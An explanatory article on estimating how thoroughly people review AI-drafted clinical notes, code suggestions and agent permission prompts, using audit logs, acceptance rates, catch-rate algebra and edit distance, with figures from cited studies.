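# Measuring Review Depth from Acceptance Rates, Edit Distance and Time on Document

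## Review depth and the traces it leaves

Professionals now approve a great deal of text drafted by AI systems, such as clinical notes, replies to patients, changes to programs and security reports. They check each draft, correct it if necessary and sign it off. Review depth is how much of a draft they examine, and how carefully, before approving it. Organisations seldom observe this directly. They estimate it from data their software already stores, chiefly how often people accept drafts, how much they change them, how long they keep them open, and the logged history of edits and approvals. Whether these data can support conclusions about review depth depends on what reviewers do between opening a draft and approving it, and on how much of that the software records.

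### One note, from opening to signature

Suppose a doctor in an outpatient clinic sees a patient with epilepsy while a microphone records the conversation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, which a large language model (a program that generates text) condenses into a draft note. This takes about a minute for a fifteen-minute visit. The doctor then reviews and approves the draft, and the note enters the patient's electronic health record.

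Opening a draft leaves a clear trace because nearly all health record systems keep an audit log, an automatic list of who did what to which patient's record and when. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* notes that hospitals have historically used these logs to investigate security breaches. Their use to measure how well doctors read came much later.

While a reviewer reads, the software records little except the passing of time. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes a few rows from a real log in which a health worker selected the encounters tab of a patient's chart at 2:15:00 and, in the next row, the tab for other orders at 2:18:23. The worker may have spent the three minutes and 23 seconds in between reading closely about past visits, or may equally have been answering a colleague's question, and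 the rows would look the same.

A doctor reviewing a draft visit note compares it with its source, which is mostly what people said in the room. She usually does this from memory and, unlike opening an old test result, this leaves no trace in the log. The recording may not be available for a later check either, because products differ in how long they keep audio, and O´Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. A reader can notice an odd sentence just by reading the draft, but can notice a missing one only by comparing the draft with what the patient said. O´Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, and they warn that omissions may be particularly hard to identify for this reason.

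The doctor judges each statement in the draft. Suppose the draft lists the patient's anti-seizure medicine as "Keppra one pump BID" (BID means twice a day). *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives this line as an example of a medication edit, with "Keppra 500 mg BID" as the corrected version. If the doctor decides that the line is wrong, her correction is an indirect trace of that decision. If she decides that the next line is right, she leaves it unchanged, and the record is the same as if she had never looked at it.

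When a clinician edits a draft, software can keep both versions and mark every word that differs, so editing leaves the richest trace of any step in the review. Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians and counted 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. They had neither the audio nor the clinicians' own account of their intentions, so they could not determine why a clinician had made a given edit, and they did not assess whether the finished notes were correct.

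Finally, the clinician signs, and the system stores her name and the time. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before acting on it. The signature is good evidence that she approved the output, but it doesn't show whether she spent ten minutes checking it or none.

Opening, editing and signing leave records, but catching an error depends on reading, comparing and judging, which leave only indirect traces or none. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a search for cues that something is wrong, and sets three conditions for success: the relevant information must be available to the overseer, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. A log can help establish availability, for instance by showing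 that the doctor had the old test results on screen, but it can't directly show whether she noticed them or interpreted them correctly.

### Coverage and care

Review depth has two components. Coverage is the share of drafts, or of one draft's content, that a person examines, and care is how closely they examine it. Someone who skims everything has full coverage but little care. Spot-checking means examining only some drafts, or only parts of each, and approving the rest unread. A doctor can spot-check within a note by reading every medication line against the chart and skipping the social history, or across notes by reading every fifth note in full.

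Reviewers shift quite readily from checking everything to spot-checking when there is a lot to review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience twenty minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the system's. On reflection, all four groups thought this was unachievable and preferred to check a subset, and one group also favoured skimming. Some participants would choose zero scores, full scores and unusual answers, where they expected the system to do worse, while others would choose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Both approaches might cover the same share of answers, but only the first has much chance of concentrating attention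 where the errors are.

### Effort, detection and the quality of the final text

Review depth is easily confused with how hard the reviewer worked, how many errors they found, and how good the final text was.

Detection needs some definitions. The draft error rate, *q*, is the share of AI drafts that contain an error that matters. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of those erroneous drafts whose error the reviewer finds and either fixes or rejects. A false alarm is a sound draft that the reviewer treats as wrong. An escaped error is one that is still in the work after approval. Here is an invented reviewer with 100 drafts, where for simplicity no draft has more than one error:

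| | Draft has an error that matters | Draft has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer corrects or rejects it as wrong | 6 (caught) | 9 (false alarms) | 15 |
| Reviewer lets it stand | 4 (escaped errors) | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The draft error rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The catch rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is 9 out of the 90 sound drafts, also 10%. The rate of escaped errors per draft is *q*(1 − *h*) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 in 100.

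An organisation that looks only at what its reviewer did knows only the right-hand column of the table, which shows 15 drafts challenged and 85 left alone. A reviewer who challenged 15 drafts at random, without reading any, would produce the same totals while catching, on average, only 1.5 of the ten errors and missing 8.5. To fill in the rest of the table, somebody has to know which drafts were wrong, either by independently checking them again or by planting known errors in them. Real records are harder to interpret, because a doctor may shorten a correct draft to suit her taste, and that change is not a false alarm.

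False alarms are counted along with catches because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) approaches oversight through signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal against noise. The theory uses both rates to separate a reviewer's general readiness to object from the ability to tell faulty and sound cases apart.

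The same catch rate can also have different causes. If errors fall evenly across the drafts, a reviewer who reads 60% of the drafts and misses nothing in them has a catch rate of 60%. So does a reviewer who reads every draft and misses four errors in ten. Their review depth differs in kind, so a manager would advise the first to read more of the drafts and the second to read more carefully.

Effort is a poor guide to error detection because people edit drafts for many reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians about their edits. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, and some of the errors they caught were serious, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. But 25 mentioned billing, legal and evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned making notes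 more professional and quicker to read. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Such an edit is sensible, but it may well change more words than correcting a dose would.

The quality of the final text is also a poor guide to review depth because it depends on the drafts as much as on the reviewer. If 2% of drafts contain an error and nobody reads them, two in 100 go out wrong. If 20% contain an error and a diligent reviewer catches four-fifths of them, four in 100 go out wrong, twice as many as in the unreviewed set. Review can still make a large difference when drafts are bad. O'Kane and colleagues cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition.

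The outcome may matter most to a regulator. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, likewise considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This is a reasonable definition of success, but it is less useful for finding out whether anybody is still reading, since an improving AI system can keep outcomes steady while review depth falls.

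### Time, keystrokes and thought

Translators faced this measurement problem well before doctors did, because they have long been paid to correct machine output, a job known as post-editing. In an influential study, Krings (2001) divided post-editing effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the work takes, technical effort is the physical work of typing, deleting and moving text, and cognitive effort is the mental work of identifying what is wrong and deciding how to fix it. According to Koponen's summary of Krings in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* (2012), temporal effort combines the other two, and cognitive effort is the decisive one.

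The number of edits can be a poor measure of how carefully a translation was reviewed. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples. One machine translation reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" where the original advised against buying, and inserting the word "not" repairs it. Another, about a device's battery life, is clumsy but perfectly understandable, and needs at least five word-level changes to become good English. Edit counts would suggest that the second translation received more attention, but the error in the first could mislead a customer, and finding it required somebody to read the source.

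Koponen looked for the same gap in a larger set of English-to-Spanish translations. She examined 37 sentences that had been changed rather little, although professional translators had said that at least half the text needed editing. These sentences were about twice as long as others that had undergone similar amounts of editing and received good marks. She suggests that length makes it harder to see what needs changing, so the effort goes into looking for it. The evidence is indirect because the translators' scores were impressions of effort. Screen (2017), in *Machine Translation and Welsh*, rejected such ratings as inaccurate and used pauses between keystrokes as a sign of thought. Of ten professional translators, some translated a 316-word text into Welsh and the others corrected a Google Translate version. The two groups did not differ significantly in time, but they did differ in cognitive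 effort as measured by pauses. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference in time is weak evidence that the times were equal. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring mental effort from time.

Time and edits agree fairly well among translators. When five professionals post-edited the same 1,047 segments for Scarton and colleagues, the rank correlation between keystrokes per character and time per word was 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement). The same agreement should not be assumed to hold for the doctor and her note. The translators had to work through every segment, so their reading could largely be taken for granted, and the measures showed how much labour each segment took. A doctor may sign a draft without having read it properly. Krings's term "cognitive effort" also refers to the effort of remedying a deficiency, while most of a careful reviewer's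 thought may go into passages that turn out to have none. Time and edit counts record temporal and technical effort, but review depth is a matter of cognitive effort, including the thought that ends in leaving the text alone.

### Where the records come from and who wants them

Health record systems supply the audit logs and paired versions described above. Code hosting platforms, where programmers store code and review one another's changes, keep each proposed change with its later revisions, comments and approvals. Document editors keep version histories. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, request permission from their users along the way. These approval prompts leave the thinnest records, and the trace of a review may be a single click. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve so many of these prompts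 that they stop paying close attention.

None of these systems records work done outside it. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research based on such logs, 22 of the articles covered acknowledged that clinical work also happens outside the record system, on paper, in conversation or in other software. A doctor who phones the pharmacy to confirm a dose has checked it better than one who glances at the screen, but her log may show only 15 seconds of inactivity.

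Organisations still want figures, partly because they are accountable for the checking. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* leaves users responsible for reviewing and validating AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for patient care, and asks boards to confirm that the arrangements are in place. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. To test whether such oversight works, Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see a choice between checklists, which are simple but potentially ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. Figures from logs are tempting because the data already exist. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* points out that the data can also be used in court, where a malpractice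 case may depend on when a clinician opened a note.

The other reason is money. Hospitals buy drafting tools largely to save clinicians' time, and every minute of editing reduces that saving. A manager who has to justify the purchase will therefore welcome a fall in editing time, but a colleague responsible for patient safety may see it as a sign that clinicians have stopped reading the drafts.

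## Acceptance rates

An acceptance rate is the share of drafts or suggestions that people approve. Software can compute it by counting clicks, so it is often the first figure an organisation has about its reviewers. Some short algebra shows why a rate of 97% could come from either a tired doctor clicking through notes or a good AI system.

### What the rate is made of

Suppose a reviewer either approves a draft as it stands or challenges it, by rejecting it or by correcting something in it as wrong. The rejection rate, *R*, is the share of drafts she challenges. With *q* and *h* as before, and *f* for the false alarm rate, her catches and false alarms add up to

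*R* = *q*·*h* + (1 − *q*)·*f*

and the acceptance rate, which here means drafts approved unchanged out of all drafts reviewed, is 1 − *R*. For the invented reviewer of the previous section, *R* is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15, so the acceptance rate is 85%.

Very different reviewers can end up with the same acceptance rate. Here are two who never raise a false alarm (*f* = 0):

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
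|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate, *q* | 3% | 20% |
| Catch rate, *h* | 100% | 15% |
| Rejection rate, *R* = *q*·*h* | 3% | 3% |
| Acceptance rate, 1 − *R* | 97% | 97% |
| Escaped errors, *q*(1 − *h*) | 0 in 100 drafts | 17 in 100 drafts |

The same difficulty arises with one reviewer over time. If her acceptance rate climbs from 90% to 97%, the drafts may have improved, she may be catching fewer errors, or she may have stopped objecting to sound drafts.

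### A ceiling on the catch rate

An audit can supply one of the missing quantities. If somebody independently checks a random sample of drafts, the organisation has an estimate of *q*. The auditor has to check the drafts as the AI system wrote them, because checking the approved versions would only count the escaped errors. Rearranging the identity gives *h* = (*R* − (1 − *q*)·*f*)/*q*, and since *f* cannot be negative,

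*h* ≤ *R*/*q*.

A reviewer can't have caught more errors than the number of drafts she challenged. Reviewer B therefore caught at most 0.03/0.20, or 15%, of the errors. This limit holds even if her false alarm rate is unknown, because any false alarms among her challenges would mean she caught fewer errors. By the same reasoning, at least *q* − *R*, or 17 errors per 100 drafts, escaped her review.

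The organisation can use the ceiling to identify poor review, but not to confirm that review is good. Reviewer A's ceiling is 100%, which is consistent with catching every error, but also with rejecting three sound drafts in every 100 and missing every error. Whenever people challenge at least as many drafts as contain errors, the ceiling is 100% or more and the organisation learns nothing from it.

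Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The algebra supports a slightly weaker claim. If *R* is zero then *h* is zero, so the operator caught none of the errors, but he may have read every draft and failed to notice them. A record with no rejections also means little when the number of drafts is small. With a draft error rate of 1%, a batch of 50 drafts has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, so even a perfect reviewer would often have nothing to reject. The chance of an error-free batch falls to 5% at about 300 drafts.

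Uncertainty in the audit makes the ceiling uncertain too. Suppose auditors find errors in 20 of 200 drafts. The estimate of *q* is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. For a reviewer who challenges 3% of drafts, the ceiling is then 30%, but it could be anywhere from 20% to 43%. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because even at 43% she would miss more than half of the errors. With a smaller audit, the range would be wider and could easily change that conclusion.

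Calculating *R* takes more care when people can edit the drafts. A doctor seldom throws away a draft visit note, because the visit needs a note and correcting the draft is usually easier than starting again. If the hospital counted only discarded drafts as rejections, *R* would be close to zero and the ceiling would wrongly suggest that she catches almost no errors. *R* has to include corrections, but the hospital can't tell from a log whether an edit corrected an error or reflected the doctor's taste. One safe option is to count every draft she changed at all. This overcounts corrections, which raises the ceiling but keeps it valid. If 20% of drafts contain an error and doctors change only 12% of drafts, they catch at most 60% of the errors. If doctors edit nearly every draft, as may well be true of visit notes, the ceiling is too high to be informative.

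Comparing reviewers is more informative when they all receive drafts of the same quality, because differences in *R* must then come from *h* and *f*. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. They gave 55 programming students the same exercise and the same code completion tool, which suggests the next line of a program as the student types and lets the student accept it by pressing Tab. Occasionally the tool offered a deliberately unsuitable line, such as one that lowered a counter the student needed to raise. The share of suggestions that students accepted with Tab had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the share of these planted lines that they accepted.

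That is a strong relationship, but part of it is arithmetic, since a student who accepts 80% of suggestions at random will also accept about 80% of the planted ones. Frequent accepters may therefore have differed from the rest in how readily they accepted suggestions, not in how well they could tell good lines from bad. Either way, a manager can reasonably look more closely at someone whose acceptance rate is unusually high among people doing the same work with the same tool.

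### Out of what total?

Published acceptance rates differ in what they count as accepted and what they divide by. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies, and clinicians open 600 of them, use 300, and send 150 of those unchanged. One could correctly report that clinicians used 30% of all drafts, used 50% of the drafts they opened, or sent 15% of all drafts unchanged.

Acceptance rate has its most settled definition in code completion. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) describe how GitHub, for its Copilot tool, counted the moments when a suggestion might be appropriate, the suggestions shown, the suggestions accepted, and the suggestions still unchanged some time later. They define the acceptance rate as the share of shown suggestions that were accepted, which was 27%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses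 the same definition and adds a cancel rate for suggestions that the developer dismisses, for example with the escape key. A suggestion that the developer types past counts as neither accepted nor cancelled. The paper's main measure is the share of all symbols written that the tool inserted, so one long accepted suggestion can affect it more than ten short ones.

A developer who leaves a suggestion alone has usually not judged it wrong. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete tasks with Copilot and then label their activities in recordings of their own sessions. The programmers accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions that appeared while they were writing instructions for the tool, quite possibly because they wanted to finish the instruction first. In the identity, such cases increase *f*, the share of sound suggestions that people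 turn down. *R* then far exceeds any plausible *q*, so the ceiling on the catch rate is useless.

Studies also define acceptance differently. Hutchison and colleagues count a suggestion as rejected if the student accepts it and immediately edits it. On average, their students accepted 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and then modified 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. If each suggestion had only one of these outcomes, as the definitions imply, the students accepted about 25% of suggestions by the study's rule, or about 50% if those they modified or deleted after accepting are included.

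For AI-drafted replies to patients, hospitals usually report a use rate: how often clinicians click "Start with Draft" instead of "Start Blank Reply". *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in three American pilots. In the pilot with the 17.5% rate, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Clinicians click before editing anything, so the use rate mostly measures how often the draft looked like a useful start. A clinician who starts with a blank reply may have found no error in the draft.

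*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure at a Dutch university hospital, where physicians began 529 of 919 replies (58%) from the draft. They kept more than 10% of the draft's text in only 227 replies, which is 43% of those begun from a draft and 25% of all replies. Some physicians may have clicked on the draft by mistake and then cleared it. The rate also varied widely by department, from 21% of replies in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, so the hospital-wide rate could rise or fall merely because one department had a busy month.

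For code changes, a difference can appear with one total and disappear with another. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project that others can review before merging. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 567 that the same developers wrote without such tools for the same projects. They counted a pull request as unrevised if it consisted of a single commit (one saved batch of changes) when the project merged it. The last row of the table shows their result recalculated with all the pull requests as the total.

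| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 567 | 567 |
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
| Merged without revision | 261 | 302 |
| … as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| … as a share of all | 46.0% | 53.3% |

Among merged pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 54.9% and 58.5%. Among all pull requests, the gap is seven percentage points, and a standard test that treats the requests as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02. Dividing by merged requests is suitable for measuring how much work the accepted changes needed, while dividing by all requests is suitable for measuring how often a change went through as submitted, which is closer to what an acceptance rate normally means.

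Neither version measures review depth very well. Reviewers may have read a single-commit change line by line and found nothing to fix, or the developer may have corrected the agent's work before submitting it. Revisions are better evidence that somebody read the change. Of the 214 agent-written requests that changed before merging, 102 had bug fixes among the revisions. But Claude co-authored revisions in 88 of the 214, so a revision doesn't always mean that a person did the correcting. Refusals are also hard to interpret. Of the 92 agent-written requests that projects turned down, 59 closed with no explanation, five existed only to trigger automated checks, and only four failed for stated technical shortcomings.

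Filtering before review changes the total in a less visible way. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that repairs failing software tests. Over three months it published nearly 1,600 proposed repairs, and engineers accepted 25.5%. The paper compares this with acceptance rates of 21% and 22% for code completions, although a complete repair is very different from a suggestion that appears while someone is typing. An automated judge had removed weak repairs before any engineer saw them. With a stricter judge, the acceptance rate would probably rise even if the engineers reviewed as before.

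### Approving commands and approving plans

Permission prompts come closest to the simple case in the algebra, because the user can only say yes or no. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

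Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The second point is enough to explain the figure. If 1% of commands were dangerous, users could reject all of them, plus some safe ones, and still approve 97%. The approval rate rules out a perfect catch rate only if more than 3% of commands deserve rejection, and the approval figures don't show whether that is so. To find out whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had to plant some, which it did in an experiment with 1,053 testers.

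Comparing commands with plans is more informative, because it shows that users of the same product do reject things when they engage with them. But this comparison is also imperfect. A plan has many parts to disagree with, and a user may reject a workable plan because she would rather do the job another way. Plans probably contain errors more often and also get rejected more often for other reasons, so users would reject plans at a higher rate even if they read commands and plans with equal care.

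An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The rise to 97% means the rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. This might reflect less attention, better-behaved models or a change in which commands still produced a prompt.

The last possibility is serious because many users had excluded some or all of their commands from the count. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and some of these rules allowed almost any command. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Commands that run this way are neither approved nor rejected, so the 97% approval rate doesn't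 include them. If an agent runs 1,000 commands and asks about 400, a user who rejects 12 has an approval rate of 97%, but her coverage is at most 40%.

The approval rate can even move in the wrong direction when users drop out of the total. Suppose two users each see 100 prompts. One approves all of them unread, and the other reads carefully and rejects six, so together they approve 97%. If the first user gets tired of clicking and turns the prompts off, the approval rate for the remaining prompts falls to 94%. On a dashboard, review would appear to have become stricter, though nobody is reading more than before.

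Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default used an automated check in place of most approval prompts. The check blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the user is prompted again after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Comparing approval rates from before and after that date would therefore mean comparing routine commands with a much smaller and more troublesome set. An organisation that tracks approval rates should also record how many actions ran without a prompt, and why.

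### Accepting first and checking later

The algebra assumes that review ends when the reviewer accepts, but in code completion it often doesn't. The programmers studied by Mozannar and colleagues accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions shown to them, and they repeatedly accepted suggestions without properly checking them, planning to do so later. They did this partly to see the code in the editor's normal colours instead of grey. They also did it when Copilot offered a program one line at a time, because an early line might refer to a function that Copilot had not yet suggested, and they couldn't judge the line until the function existed.

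Programmers behaved differently after the two kinds of acceptance. They had an 18% chance of editing a suggestion if they had checked it before accepting, and a 53% chance if they had put off checking. After putting it off, they immediately checked the suggestion 53.2% of the time. A log that ends with the Tab key would record all of these as identical acceptances, so it would overstate how much of the code people had approved and miss the errors they fixed a minute later. Those corrections also belong in *R*, because omitting them makes the ceiling *R*/*q* too low.

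Deferred checking is sensible when writing code, because unfinished code does little harm while it is still in an editor. It is much riskier with a permission prompt, where the command runs as soon as the user approves it and may delete something that nobody can restore. Signing a clinical note falls in between, because the doctor can correct the note later but a colleague may already have acted on it.

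Mozannar and colleagues recommend also measuring how many accepted suggestions survive in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had already defined such a measure, the persistence rate, as the share of accepted suggestions that remain unchanged after 30, 120, 300 or 600 seconds, with a looser version that allows limited changes. Because the persistence rate is calculated from accepted suggestions rather than all suggestions shown, it can change independently of the acceptance rate. If people accept 40% of the suggestions they see and keep half of those, 20% of the suggestions shown survive, the same share as if they had accepted 20% and kept them all.

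Neither rate was originally a measure of scrutiny. Ziegler and colleagues looked for metrics that matched how productive developers felt, and the acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, a modest 0.24. This gave suppliers a reason to raise it. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for characters that developers accept and retain. A customer could not have told from the acceptance rate whether it had moved because GitHub changed what it optimised for or because developers were reading more or less carefully.

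Retention over months is harder still to interpret. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways to see why earlier studies disagreed about whether agent-written code lasts longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people modified its lines sooner than human-written ones when the calculation treated every line as independent, but only three showed this when the calculation allowed for lines in the same project changing together. For agents working under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

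Even a well-measured retention rate is weak evidence about the original review. Developers change sound code whenever they add a feature, and Rahman and colleagues report that Sawada and colleagues found extending features to be the most common reason for changing AI-generated files. Code that is unchanged after a month may be correct, or it may be in a file that nobody has opened since.

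## Edit distance between the draft and the final text

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn the draft into the final text. It measures how much the draft changed, while an acceptance rate records only whether it changed. Hospitals and suppliers often report edit distance as a percentage of words changed or kept.

### Counting the changes

The standard measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one text into the other, counted in characters or whole words. For example, a doctor might change the draft line "patient denies chest pain" to "denies chest pain today". All four words differ when compared position by position, but the distance counted in words is two, because the doctor only needs to delete "patient" and add "today".

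A computer finds the smallest number of edits by solving shorter versions of the problem first and storing the answers in a grid. The draft's words go down the side, and the final text's words go along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the draft up to that row's word and the final text up to that column's word.

| | (nothing) | denies | chest | pain | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
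| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| patient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| denies | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| chest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| pain | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The top row is the cost of writing the final text from nothing, at one insertion per word, and the first column is the cost of deleting the draft. Every other cell depends on three neighbours. A step down deletes a draft word and costs 1. A step to the right inserts a word and also costs 1. A diagonal step pairs two words, which costs nothing if they are identical and 1 if one replaces the other. The computer keeps the cheapest option. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the first *i* words of the draft and the first *j* words of the final text, then

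*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{*D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*}

where *c* is 0 for identical words and 1 otherwise. The answer, 2, is in the bottom right-hand corner.

The calculation compares only the draft and the final text. If the doctor typed a sentence and then deleted it, the distance is the same as if she had never typed it. Only a record of her keystrokes would show that she had.

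### Dividing by length

Twenty changed words are a lot in a 30-word reply but few in a 600-word report, so most published figures are the edit distance divided by a text length. They don't all use the same length. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a result between 0 and 100%, while dividing by the length of the final text can give more than 100%. If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else, her 300 deletions are 75% of the draft's length but 300% of the final note's.

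Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used a figure from the supplier of the drafting tool. The figure is the number of word-level edits divided by the number of words in the final note. They describe it as the percentage of AI-generated words that physicians changed, but the formula also counts words that physicians added. If a doctor adds 50 words to a 200-word draft and keeps every word the AI system wrote, the figure is 20%.

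Machine translation researchers use a version of edit distance called translation edit rate (TER). *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the amount of editing a person would have to do to make a system's output exactly match a reference translation. It is usually calculated by dividing the number of edits by the length of the reference. *Word Error Rate* notes that TER also allows a block of words to move as a unit. Moving a 40-word paragraph elsewhere in a note can count as 80 word-level edits under Levenshtein distance (40 deletions and 40 insertions), but counts as one edit under TER.

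Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) compares a system's output with a corrected version of that output. Comparing an AI draft with the note a doctor signed is much the same calculation. Snover and colleagues found that HTER agreed with human judgments of translations better than BLEU did, a common automatic score based on overlapping phrases.

HTER, however, uses the edits to estimate how bad the draft was, assuming that the corrected text is right. If a reviewer misses an error, HTER falls and the draft looks better, so measuring review depth from the edits again requires a separate estimate of how bad the draft was.

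### Small corrections and large rewrites

Changing "5 mg" to "0.5 mg" adds two characters and cuts the dose to a tenth. It substitutes one word, or half a percent of a 200-word note. Guo and colleagues found a clinician replacing "Lexapro" with "escitalopram" in a real note, which takes nine character changes and leaves the patient on the same medicine. Restyling a correct paragraph may change 60 words without correcting an error. An organisation that counted a note as reviewed only if at least 5% of it had changed would therefore exclude some of the most valuable corrections.

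Guo and colleagues sorted 713 edited passages from their 200 notes by subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, with some passages counted more than once. Swaps between everyday and medical language came up in only 7.2%. The categories record what an edit was about, but not whether the draft was wrong. Correcting a dose and replacing a brand name both count as medication edits, so these figures don't show that clinicians mostly correct facts.

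Their interviews with 30 clinicians help to fill this gap, because they asked people why they edit. Together, the two studies suggest four types:

| Type of edit | Example | Usual size | What the reviewer probably did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | A hospital stay becomes an emergency department visit | Often a word or two | Compared the statement with the source or with memory |
| Omission filled | The doctor adds symptoms that the patient denied having | A phrase or several sentences | Remembered something the draft lacked |
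| Restructuring | A long paragraph becomes a numbered plan | Large, especially if text moves | Worked through the text, perhaps without checking its facts |
| Style | "Pain" becomes "myalgia" | Anything from one word to the whole note | Read the wording |

Much of the editing fills in omissions. In interviews with Guo and colleagues, 25 of the 30 clinicians said they edit notes to make them more complete or more precise for their specialty. One described a draft that mentioned a fractured wrist but not where the fracture was or what surgery followed.

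Some edits are hard to assign to one type. A clinician who changes "due to" to "likely due to" may be correcting an error, since one interviewee said the tool presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor says aloud that tests are still needed. Another clinician may add "likely" as routine legal protection. The eight people who coded the notes all had experience in health informatics research, but they reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.568, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The same cases will probably be hard to sort automatically.

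### The figures from clinics

Taylor and colleagues ran their pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe to create 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Because of technical problems, the supplier could provide the edit measure for only 960 notes. Family practice and internal medicine accounted for 935 of these, and three specialties were missing. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

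Missing values can be misleading. If a dashboard stored them as zeros, it would show 6,728 of the 7,545 notes, or 89%, as unedited.

The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and found at least one error with a risk of serious harm in 19 (5.3%). Physicians changed 85% of the measured notes, so the ceiling on the catch rate from the previous section is well over 100% and can't show whether they caught these errors.

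A heavily edited draft may not have been a bad one, since doctors may edit for reasons other than repairing errors. Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) gave the maximum score to at least the middle half of 26 drafts, yet their median edit was 34.4%, compared with 8.3% in family practice. This may be a matter of personal habit, because there were only three otolaryngologists and only 21 of their notes had an edit measure.

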